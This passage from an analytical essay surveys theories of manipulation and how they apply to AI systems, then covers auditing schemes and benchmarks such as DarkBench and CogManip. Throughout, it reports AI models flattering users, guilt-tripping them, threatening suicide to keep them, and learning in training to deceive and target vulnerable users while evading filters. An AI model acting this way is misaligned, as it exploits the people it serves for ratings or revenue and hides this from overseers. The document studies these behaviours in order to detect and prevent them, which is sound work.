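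The ratings show how much depends on context. Participants gave friendliness the highest score for covertness and the lowest for harm, even though the imagined speaker might have been talking them into theft. They were rating friendliness in general, which usually has no criminal purpose. Ratings also varied with personality. The 21 participants most inclined to resist being told what to do rated the techniques as more harmful, more effective and more covert than the 16 least inclined did. A study that described particular conversations might find more agreement, because participants would know who was speaking and what the speaker wanted.

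### Judging an influence without a definition

Some philosophers doubt that we need a definition of manipulation to answer moral questions about it. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is not wrong as such. When it is wrong, the wrong is "nothing over and above" the infringement of some other right. On her view, Jones might wrong his voters by violating a right not to be deceived, and saying that he also manipulated them would not identify a further wrong. This would explain why so many harmless influences resemble manipulation, since they work in similar ways without infringing anyone's rights.

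It is difficult to find a violated right in every wrongful case. Janice has a right to spend her own money on a holiday, but Mike only made her feel guilty. He did not take the money or stop her from going. Gibert could say that people have a right not to have others make them feel worse than they should, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that we must have independent reason to believe in such rights. A right introduced just to cover guilt trips would be a relabeled right against manipulation. Alternatively, Gibert could deny that Mike did anything seriously wrong.

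Barnhill wrote in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the specific feature that led someone to complain of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. For example, critics of a company that makes subscriptions tiresome to cancel can point out that it uses customers' impatience to keep their money, without having to prove that this is manipulation. The company's defenders then have to justify the practice. The same approach would suit the surgeon who quotes only the survival rate.

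Barnhill's advice works best when a single feature is troubling by itself, but sometimes the trouble comes from a combination. There may be little wrong with a cafeteria whose layout steers diners towards fruit without their noticing, or with a salesman who openly earns a commission. Diners would have more reason to complain if the cafeteria's owner took payments from a supplier and used the same unnoticed layout to sell more of the supplier's most expensive cakes. Someone following the advice should therefore ask about the features together as well as one at a time.

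## Intention, and whether an AI system can manipulate

Most of the manipulators in these examples know what they are doing. Jones quotes Scripture to win votes, and Hansel sulks to get Chinese food. Hanna, Renzo and Noggle all include an intention in their definitions of manipulation. If they are right, a chatbot can manipulate people only if it has intentions of its own or carries out somebody else's. But people sometimes manipulate others without intending to.

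### People who manipulate without meaning to

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation requires only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator has to want the other person to do something, and be reckless about how she gets them to do it. She doesn't have to want to mislead them or play on their feelings, and she may not be aware of her aim. Suppose Mike had wanted his daughter to stay at home, and said whatever came into his head until she gave in. On Baron's view he would still have manipulated her, though he never decided to make her feel guilty.

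This fits Baron's earlier suggestion that manipulativeness is a vice, a tendency to go too far in trying to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back too much, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. People can have a vice without planning to exercise it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that coercion also goes too far, so we can't identify manipulative influence by this vice alone.

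Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives lavish presents to relatives who she feels neglect her. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. A more natural reply is that she unconsciously intends to make her relatives feel guilty. If so, the example shows that manipulators can be unaware of their intentions, but not that they can manipulate without having any.

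Small children seem to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. Some adults do it out of habit, and Len Bowers describes manipulation as an integral part of how some patients with personality disorders deal with other people. We may blame a toddler or a patient less, but a theory that implied they could not manipulate anyone would be hard to believe. All these people want something, though, and it is less clear that a piece of software does.

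### An algorithm that keeps whatever sells

Suppose a company uses software that varies the wording and layout of its website, shows each version to some visitors, and keeps the one that brings in the most money. Klenk notes that automated testing tools can already put the winning design into use without anyone approving it. That design might spread the cancellation form over four tiresome pages. If a designer had chosen this form because it wore customers out, we would call it manipulation. Here the designer asked only for more revenue, and the software selected the form because it brought in the most.

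One response is that manipulation requires intention, so this isn't manipulation. Customers could still complain that the form cost them money. Sven Nyholm's more accommodating view, as the encyclopedia entry reports it, is that technologies can exert "manipulation-like" influences. This avoids attributing a mind to the software but leaves open whether such influences are wrong for the same reasons as manipulation.

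The entry also attributes to Jessica Pepp and her co-authors the view that technologies manipulate in a looser sense. Their own summary, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), makes the stronger claim that an algorithm can manipulate people in a literal and precise sense. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing Americans of all political views extremist videos urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, and others are horrified but cannot look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen, but Pepp and her co-authors think the algorithm itself manipulates these viewers.

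But if manipulation didn't require intention, far too many things would count as manipulative. Pepp and her co-authors give the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink. He is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. They therefore count a feature or behaviour as manipulative only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and is also there partly because it has this effect. The stranger doesn't look that way because of the effect on Daniel, whereas the algorithm shows extremist videos because they keep people watching.

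Biologists similarly explain that some moths have eye-like spots on their wings because the spots frighten birds, though nobody designed them for that. The condition gives a sensible result for the website. The four-page form is manipulative if the software kept it because it stops people from cancelling, but not if the law requires every question on it.

The condition is more useful than the idea of bypassing reason that Pepp and her co-authors attach to it. Someone who gives up on the four-page form may have thought clearly and decided that cancelling was not worth the trouble. The condition, which concerns why the form is there, would work equally well with pressure or trickery in place of bypassing.

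Another view, also described in the encyclopedia entry, is that the website manipulates people if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it. But two companies' software could produce identical cancellation forms, even though one designer had checked thoroughly for such problems and missed this one, while the other had never checked. It would be odd to say that only the second company's customers had been manipulated. The designer's carelessness seems to affect who is to blame more than what happened to the customers.

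Klenk separates these questions in an earlier chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He argues that manipulative behaviour may cause manipulated behaviour, but that manipulated behaviour needs its own account. He proposes that it is behaviour explained by an injustice. On this view, a customer could have been manipulated even if nobody behaved manipulatively towards her. We would also have to decide whether the four-page form is unjust before deciding whether it manipulates anyone.

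### Klenk's indifference account

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk begins with people who don't seem to want anyone to make a mistake. A politician who doesn't care about the environment wins election by giving voters excellent arguments for protecting it, because she has noticed that they care about it. A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils will take more of it. He wants them to eat well and doesn't care whether they reason badly when they choose it.

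Klenk thinks philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to intend. A persuader wants the other person to change because that person sees reasons to, while a manipulator uses whatever will produce the change. If a manipulator offers good reasons, he does so only because they work. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness or negligence, but settled on indifference because manipulators often plan with great care. He compares it to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

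The first step in applying the account is to ask whether the influence has an aim, which excludes accidents such as the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel. The second is to ask why the influencer chose that method. The influence is manipulative if the influencer chose the method only because it would work, rather than because it would reveal reasons to the target. Revealing reasons means helping someone act on good reasons because she recognises them, and emotions can help with this. A health ministry is therefore not manipulating smokers if it prints a photograph of a diseased lung to make them appreciate the danger, but it is manipulating them if it prints the photograph only because doing so reduces cigarette sales.

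None of this has to refer to a mind. Klenk points out that animals have goals and that even simple artefacts have functions. The function of a button offering the next video, for example, may be to keep people watching. If its function does not include revealing reasons to watch, the button is manipulative, whatever its designers were thinking. The software that tests websites is manipulative too, because it keeps a page based on the money it brings in, without checking whether the page helps customers see a reason to buy. The same applies to the procedure in Hackenburg and colleagues' study in which one model wrote several replies and another picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind.

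Klenk also tried to state the account more exactly, as two conditions that an influencer must meet to avoid manipulating someone. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if the chosen one had not revealed reasons to the target. The second is that the chosen method would reveal reasons to the target. The politician fails the first condition, because she would have used bad arguments if they had won more votes.

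The second condition has two problems. Klenk added it because of Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*. If the only way to influence Spock is to show him written proofs, then every available method reveals reasons, and nobody could fail the first condition with him. But a written proof also meets the second condition, so adding it does not make Spock any easier to manipulate. The second condition also wrongly counts some people as manipulative. A teacher who tries hard to explain a proof but only confuses her class fails it, because her method revealed no reasons to them, yet nobody would call her manipulative. The informal version fits her case better because it depends on why she chose her explanation, not on whether it succeeded.

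### How much the account covers

The indifference account has trouble with some familiar cases. A candidate wears a smart suit to an interview because it makes a good impression, not because it reveals reasons to hire him, so under this account he is a manipulator. Klenk accepts much of this. He thinks lovers often manipulate each other, and parents their small children, quite innocently, and that whether it is wrong depends on the context. That is consistent, but it means that a regulator who had shown a practice to be manipulative would still have to show that it was wrong.

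Pressure poses another difficulty for Klenk's account. In one of his examples, a terrible cook called Mark tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Klenk counts this as manipulation, but he also says that coercers differ from manipulators because a threat has to give its victim a good reason to comply. Mark's threat gives his wife a reason to eat, just as a robber's gun gives his victim a reason to hand over the wallet. The account needs something more to explain why only Mark is a manipulator.

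Klenk worries that every generative AI system might turn out to be manipulative, because a language model produces likely text, which is not necessarily text that reveals reasons. The requirement that influence have a goal partly avoids this conclusion, since a system that only predicts the next word is not trying to change anyone. But developers also train chatbots to win people's approval, which gives the chatbots a goal involving the user. If a chatbot explains a theorem correctly because people approve of correct explanations, it has the same motive, so to speak, as the politician with her excellent arguments.

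Klenk suggests comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that particular user. A mismatch would be a sign that the system is indifferent to revealing reasons. For example, a mattress shop's chatbot might tell a customer that other people with bad backs choose the Alba, when a reply meant to inform her would have explained how firm it is. The comparison could be useful, but somebody has to decide what the ideal reply would be, and a mismatch could also mean that the chatbot is not very good. The comparison would also miss any system that gives the ideal reply for the wrong reason.

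Perhaps it should miss them. The salesman who tells the truth only because his shop sacks staff who mislead customers does not seem to be a manipulator. On the informal version of the account he probably is one, since he chose the truth to keep his job. But he meets the first of Klenk's two conditions, because he would have dropped a sales pitch that misled the customer. That condition gives the better answer in his case, and a company could aim to meet it by training a chatbot so that misleading and badgering replies always scored badly. The chatbot would then avoid such replies even though its ultimate goal was still to sell mattresses.

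### Acting as if

Computer scientists have approached the problem by looking at how developers train AI systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward. If a path runs through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to change them. For example, a system that is rewarded for viewing time might get someone to start a ten-part series, because people dislike abandoning what they have put time into.

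An incentive to manipulate is not enough to make a system manipulative, because the system may never discover how to exploit it. Carroll and colleagues therefore look for intent, which they define by behaviour. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They say this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and does not absolve its designers. Intent alone would be too broad a test, because software that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it plans changes in what students believe.

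Carroll and colleagues say that a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", and does so intentionally and covertly. Covertness depends on whether people know the specific ways the system is trying to change them. The researchers also discuss harm, which depends on how people would have fared without the system, but they leave it out of their definition, partly because people disagree politically about which changes in belief are harmful.

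The words "as if" mean that the definition can cover systems that nobody trained. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender with random settings that happens, in many different situations, to influence its users covertly in ways that keep them watching. They count it as manipulative because it behaves as if it aimed to keep people watching. Pepp and her co-authors would presumably disagree, since the effect on users does not explain why the recommender behaves this way.

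But almost anything could be described as pursuing some aim, because for any behaviour one can invent an objective that scores exactly that behaviour as one and everything else as zero. Carroll and colleagues suggest considering only objectives that are simpler to state than the behaviour they explain. A system that covertly influences one person in one situation and otherwise acts at random would then probably not be manipulative, because describing its supposed aim would take as long as listing what it did. They admit that a harder problem remains, because an AI system might represent the world so differently from us that its planning does not look like planning to influence anyone, even if it has that result.

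The table compares their definition and Klenk's account with the features that philosophers usually discuss.

| Feature | Carroll and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed reasoning | Not required | Not required, since good arguments can be manipulative |
| Trickery | Not required, though deception is a special case | Not required |
| Covertness | Required | Not required |
| Pressure | Counts only if people do not see how it works | Counts if the influencer chose it only because it works |
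| Self-serving aims | The system must act as if it gains, but the person need not lose | The influencer needs a goal, but nobody has to gain or lose |
| Intention | The behaviour must look planned | A goal or function is enough |

The two accounts differ most on open pressure. Carroll and colleagues regard influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they have not accepted it. By that definition, a companion app's pleas not to leave would be coercion, and so would a teenager's nagging, although people can refuse both. Klenk's account fits these cases better. Carroll and colleagues' definition may be easier to test, since an investigator can look for a pattern in what a system does without deciding what counts as revealing reasons to someone.

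Theories of manipulation can disagree about the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide if its user left. Carroll and colleagues warn that models can learn manipulation by imitating people as well as by being rewarded for it, and this threat may have come from a character in a novel. If so, it wasn't selected because it kept users, and Pepp and her co-authors' condition may not apply. The threat wasn't covert either, so a definition that requires covertness would exclude it. Yet it frightened a person into staying, which is a reason to doubt that either definition covers all the influence worth worrying about.

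### Models trained on user feedback

In 2023 Carroll and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of a language model that learned to influence people covertly to get higher ratings from them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

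Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies during training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes made the manipulation subtler. Because language models played the users, the experiment shows what training can produce if some people reward manipulation, but not how many real people do.

Carroll and colleagues discuss one test of intent: whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. These models did target people selectively, depending on what would earn a good rating. But a model might only have learned which kinds of reply go with which kinds of user, without any plan. On Klenk's account, whether it had a plan makes no difference, because the training favoured whatever pleased people either way.

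A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, though nobody at the company had intended it to. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

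Competition for customers can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Although the audiences were again simulated, the result suggests that telling a model to be honest may not be enough when it is rewarded for selling.

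Conlon and Schwardmann found in 2026 that people liked a chatbot less when it flattered them more. This is some reassurance, because it means training on ratings need not push every model towards more flattery. But the finding concerns the average user. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, most users gave the models no reason to manipulate them, and the models manipulated the rest. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would probably not notice this manipulation.

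### Who is responsible

Whether a machine can manipulate matters least when a person uses it to manipulate someone. A fraudster might have a model write a text message that seems to come from a child in distress, then send it to the parent to get money. The fraudster intends to trick the parent, so this counts as manipulation even under a definition that requires intention, and the model is a tool.

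A company that deploys a manipulative system is in a different position. A companion app's characters may plead with users who say goodbye even if nobody at the company wrote the pleas. Training may have produced them, or the model may have picked them up from human writing. But the company can see that users who receive the pleas stay longer, and it may earn more as a result. If it leaves the pleas in place, it resembles the shop that keeps whichever page sells best, except that the company knows what it is keeping. Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness describes such a company well, whether or not anyone there wanted to make users feel guilty.

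The Instagram engineer, by contrast, neither chose the extremist videos nor knew about them. One could call the algorithm the manipulator, but it cannot apologise or pay compensation, and a company might welcome being able to blame it. In the Cardiff University post, Pepp and her co-authors argue instead that if algorithms can manipulate people without anyone intending it, an engineer's innocent intentions are irrelevant, and companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems.

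Manipulation that nobody chose may soon become deliberate, because a company that carries on after user complaints or an audit reveal the pattern is choosing it. This gives companies a reason not to look, so a rule based only on what they knew would be a poor one. Outsiders cannot easily investigate in their place. Carroll and colleagues note that the owners of possibly manipulative systems have little incentive to let independent researchers in, and that studying such systems without permission usually breaches the user agreement. Some effects may take months to appear, and researchers also need to know how people would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues conclude that companies and regulators should not wait for certainty before taking precautions, such as making systems easier to audit.

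## Classifying what AI systems say to people

Auditors have to classify chatbot messages even if philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. No rule for combining the four features classified every test case correctly, so it makes sense to ask about each feature separately, add a fifth question about covertness, and report all the answers. From separate answers, a company can learn what to fix, such as an assistant that conceals who pays for its recommendations, which it couldn't learn from a single score like "40% manipulative."

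### Why the words are not enough

Klenk doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from the words of a message. He points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation. A child might say it about a toy that his father promised him, or a gambler about money that his sister never agreed to lend. Klenk grants that software can flag hate speech by looking for any of several signs, but he thinks a similar detector for manipulation would also need to know why the speaker chose the words, and other circumstances that are hard to identify.

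This objection is strong against software that judges a single sentence, but weaker against an investigator who can also read the rest of the conversation, the system's instructions and the company's contracts. Earlier messages may show whether anybody promised anything, and the instructions may show what the company wanted the system to achieve. A chatbot is in one respect easier to investigate than a person, because an investigator can send it the same question a hundred times and change a single detail, such as whether a product has a sponsor. But the company usually controls the instructions and contracts, so an outsider may be able to read only what the chatbot said.

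### What to ask about a message

| Feature | Question | Best evidence | Answer "unknown" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Does the message work through something other than a good reason, or make the target worse at weighing reasons? | The text, read together with what the target asked | It is unclear what the target was trying to decide |
| Trickery | Does it encourage a false belief, a misplaced emotion or misdirected attention? | The text, checked against the facts, including any it omits | Nobody has checked the facts, or nobody knows how the target understood the message |
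| Covertness | Is the target unaware of the influence, its method, its source or its aim? | The system's instructions, compared with what the target saw | The instructions are secret |
| Pressure | Does the speaker make refusing costly or unpleasant? | The text, and what happens to people who refuse | The words could be either a threat or a neutral warning |
| Self-serving aims | Does whoever runs the system gain while the target loses? | Who pays, what the training rewarded, and how the target fared | The contracts are secret, or any loss would take months to appear |

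An investigator who answers "unknown" should also write down what would settle the question, such as the shop's contract with a manufacturer. Otherwise, someone summarizing the results is likely to count the unknowns as "no", and a company could improve its results by withholding documents.

A message may change someone's mind simply because it is convincing, so its success is not evidence of manipulation. The target's replies can be more informative. Smith and colleagues, who built the DISARM interface, sorted users' replies into types. Some users challenged the chatbot's reasoning, some asked whether it had a hidden agenda, some told it to stop manipulating them, and some just typed "okay". A user who asks about a hidden agenda at least suspects one, which is relevant to whether the influence was covert. An "okay" is harder to interpret because the user may have agreed or given up.

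A long message can combine rational persuasion with manipulation, so it is often better to label each claim or appeal separately. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites scientifically proven health benefits and also shames the client about his body. Citing the benefits is rational persuasion, and the shaming is manipulation. A single label for the whole speech would hide one or the other.

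### Five messages

Suppose a companion app answers a goodbye with "Leaving already? I'll just sit here in the dark until you come back." A shopping assistant says, "I'd buy the Corva kettle. The other two are fine, but rather noisy." In an example from Klenk, a diet app looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A political chatbot says, "I work for the campaign for a tram line. When Northtown built one, car traffic in the centre fell by 10%." And a general assistant answers a business plan with "Brilliant! You were born to run a restaurant."

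Someone who had only these words could answer as follows:

| Message | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Covertness | Pressure | Self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Shopping assistant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Diet app | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Campaign chatbot | No | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
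| Assistant praising a plan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Seventeen of the 25 answers are "unknown", which supports Klenk's objection. Context can settle most of them.

The kettle is the easiest case. If the assistant is instructed to favour the Corva and not to mention that its manufacturer pays the shop, the influence is covert. If measurements also show that the other two kettles are no louder, the remark about their noise is a trick that gives the customer a bad reason to buy. If the Corva costs more and is no better, the shop gains at her expense. But if the other kettles really are noisy, the advice may be good despite the hidden payment, and covertness is the only feature left. Reading the contract alone would not be enough to distinguish these two situations.

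Whether the companion's message is trickery depends on whether the user half believes that somebody is waiting in the dark. Either way, it counts as pressure because it makes leaving unpleasant. Records of how the company chose the message would help show whether the influence was covert. The company may have tried several farewells and kept the one that delayed people longest, which few users would guess. Whether the user loses anything depends on what she was leaving to do. A ten-minute delay may not matter on a Sunday afternoon, but it could matter if she already sleeps too little.

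The diet app is harder to classify. If the meal was a slice of birthday cake, shame is plainly excessive and the message is a trick. A user who had switched on a "strict coach" setting would know what the app was doing and why, so the influence would not be covert. Klenk mentions that some people may willingly adopt health assistants that use manipulative tactics, but leaves open whether this makes the tactics legitimate. The answer for self-serving aims might remain "unknown" even if the company published everything, because shame could lead this user to eat better or to start skipping meals, and nobody would know which for months.

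The campaign's chatbot does well if its figure is accurate and representative. If the campaign knew of three other cities where a tram line made no difference to traffic, quoting Northtown alone would misdirect the listener's attention, even though she knows she is hearing from one side. Whether she loses by supporting the tram depends on whether the tram is a good idea, which an auditor need not decide. On Klenk's indifference account, the auditor would also need to find out whether the campaign would have used a false figure if that had worked better.

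How to classify the praise depends on what the user asked. If she describes a plan to remortgage her house and open a restaurant with no experience, and asks whether it is sound, the reply gives her a false belief and no reasons. It is also self-serving if the company trains the assistant to win good ratings and she loses the house. But if she signed the lease months ago and asks for encouragement the night before opening, the same words are what a kind friend would say.

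### Three lists of manipulative behaviour

Researchers who label thousands of messages usually work from a list of behaviours. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses eight manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics that someone can label and count in a message. The team took the cues from El-Sayed and colleagues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses six categories of "dark pattern", a term for designs that steer users against their own intentions. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen strategies. The table places each item beside the feature it most resembles.

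| Feature | Google DeepMind's cues | CogManip's strategies | DarkBench's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Making users doubt their own perception | Flattery and excessive empathy; fostering dependence | Fostering friendship to retain users |
| Trickery | Exaggerated fear; maligning an out-group; doubt about other people and institutions; false promises | Fabrication; faked authority; doubling down on an error; denying facts; obfuscation; blaming the user's outlook; echoing the user's mistakes; bluffing | Sycophancy; posing as a person; changing the meaning of a text while rewording it ("sneaking") |
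| Covertness | – | Feigned concessions; pretending to share the user's goals; pretending to be neutral | – |
| Pressure | Guilt; social conformity; false urgency or scarcity | False urgency; emotional blackmail | – |
| Self-serving aims | – | – | Favouring the chatbot's own maker |
| None of these | – | – | Harmful content |

Several items could go in more than one row. False urgency tricks people about how much time they have and presses them to hurry, and gaslighting both tricks people and attacks their ability to reason. Harmful content fits in no row because it is a different problem from manipulation. For example, one DarkBench prompt asks for a persuasive essay by an imaginary doctor in favour of starvation diets. A chatbot that writes it has done something dangerous but has not manipulated the person who asked.

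Whether an honest statement counts as manipulative depends on how each cue is defined. Google DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear requires exaggerating or inventing a danger, so an honest warning does not count. Its definition of an appeal to guilt covers making someone feel that they have done wrong, even if they have. A father who tells his daughter that she should return the money she embezzled would therefore be using a manipulative cue. "Doubt in environment" covers raising questions about information from other people or the news media, whether or not the questions are fair, so a chatbot that correctly says a newspaper got a story wrong might also be using one.

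No list covers all the troubling messages. The remark about noisy kettles matches none of Google DeepMind's cues, and DarkBench's brand bias category covers only the chatbot's own company and products, not a sponsor's. Google DeepMind's list also omits praise for a bad plan, though the other two include sycophancy. Kran and colleagues left out "confirmshaming" (making people feel bad about declining) because they thought chatbots rarely did anything like it. De Freitas and colleagues later audited companion apps and found many replies to goodbyes that came close to it.

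### What the benchmarks found

Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out dark patterns and sent them to 14 models, all now outdated. In one prompt, a lonely user asked the chatbot to talk to her every day. A Llama model replied that it would be delighted, while Claude 3 Opus replied that it could not commit to daily talks. Three of the 14 models then judged every reply. The table shows how often each judge found a dark pattern and how well the judges agreed with human annotators. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

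| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| Retaining users | 49% | 73% | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful content | 56% | 50% | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Posing as a person | 18% | 40% | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |
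| All categories | 32% | 43% | 48% | 0.70–0.75 |

The paper's headline figure, that dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases, matches GPT-4o's judgements. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it would have been 32%. The ranking of the models varies less between judges than the totals do. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate under every judge, though it was itself one of the judges. Kran and colleagues also found that the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others towards brand bias in Gemini models. They chose prompts likely to elicit dark patterns, so these figures don't measure how often people encounter them in ordinary use.

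Yue and colleagues tested newer models in longer conversations. They wrote 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. In each one, GPT-4o played a user and one of 13 models played the assistant for four turns. GPT-4o also scored the results from 0 to 10 on each of the fifteen strategies. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine models. These four are among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 is comparably capable and scored lower, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative.

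The most common strategies were flattery, pretending to share the user's goals and pretending to be neutral. Two blatant ones, denying facts and doubling down on an error, never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think ordinary safety training penalises such open gaslighting but leaves the subtler strategies in place.

These scores do not show how often the models manipulate people unprompted, because each assistant received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses under the heading "User Vulnerabilities". The judge could read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its replies, and was told that even one extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation and that it should not give a score of 0 lightly. This is a reasonable way to compare how models behave when a company gives them a bad assignment, but it is bound to overestimate the amount of manipulation.

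The same caution applies to the results about users. The simulated user gave up more of her own judgement in conversations with higher manipulation scores, with a correlation of –0.89 between the total score and her resistance. Emotional blackmail had the closest link to lower resistance (–0.81), followed by fostering dependence (–0.73). But the same judge rated both manipulation and resistance, so one impression of a conversation could have shaped both ratings. The researchers also built some of the effect into the experiment by telling the simulated user that she had a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant hit on a weakness.

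Another test shows how much a system's instructions can matter. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its average score for fostering dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When they told it to push for a particular outcome, both scores rose. Users' resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either instruction. An auditor who tested DeepSeek-V3.2 without knowing what instructions a product gives it could easily misjudge that product.

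### How far raters agree

Raters agree most when a label describes something visible in the text. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, two of the researchers sorted 300 exchanges by type of reply, with labels such as validation, caring and probing. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 between the two researchers and similar between each of them and a Gemini model, at 0.70 and 0.59. In DarkBench, most of the disagreements between raters concerned labels that require interpretation, such as sneaking, where a rater has to decide whether a reworded opinion still means the same thing.

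Agreement gets worse when the label is manipulation itself. In Yue and colleagues' study, fourteen annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two annotators for each. Their scoring habits differed widely, and some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while the AI judge mostly stayed between 20 and 40. Even after the researchers adjusted for these habits, the correlation between human and AI scores was only 0.46. This is strong evidence that the two sets of scores are related, but either set accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Yue and colleagues nevertheless regard the correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

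Akbulut and colleagues tested their own AI judge more severely. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. They then collected harder cases, replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. The judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts reviewed a small number of these hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement with laypeople was –0.046, slightly worse than chance.

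The researchers suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of the cues than laypeople have. That may be so, but 0.15 is very low. The result is also a problem for the common practice of training models on people's ratings. Klenk warns that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation, so a model trained on their ratings might learn to avoid only the obvious kind. A persuasive system might also change people's views of what counts as manipulation, and he argues that designers should not simply revise their definition to match.

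The low agreement on hard cases suggests that training more raters will not be enough. Asking them narrower questions might help. Two people who disagree about whether a message is manipulative may still agree that it claims a discount ends tonight, and a third person can check whether that is true.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Counting cues shows how a system talks to people, but not how it affects them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They distinguish propensity, how often a system uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it.

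Each person considered a question about public policy, investment or health. One policy question was whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the investment experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative cues in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or make things up in the other half.

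The researchers measured views on a 100-point scale. They counted people who began on the opposite side as having changed their view if they crossed the midpoint, and people who began neutral or in agreement if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Participants could then use bonus money to act on their view, for example by donating it to a campaign, investing it or spending it on a trial of the supplement. The percentages below are based on the counts the researchers report.

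| Outcome | Topic | Read cards | AI with a hidden aim | AI also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became much surer | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Investment | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Committed money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
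| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

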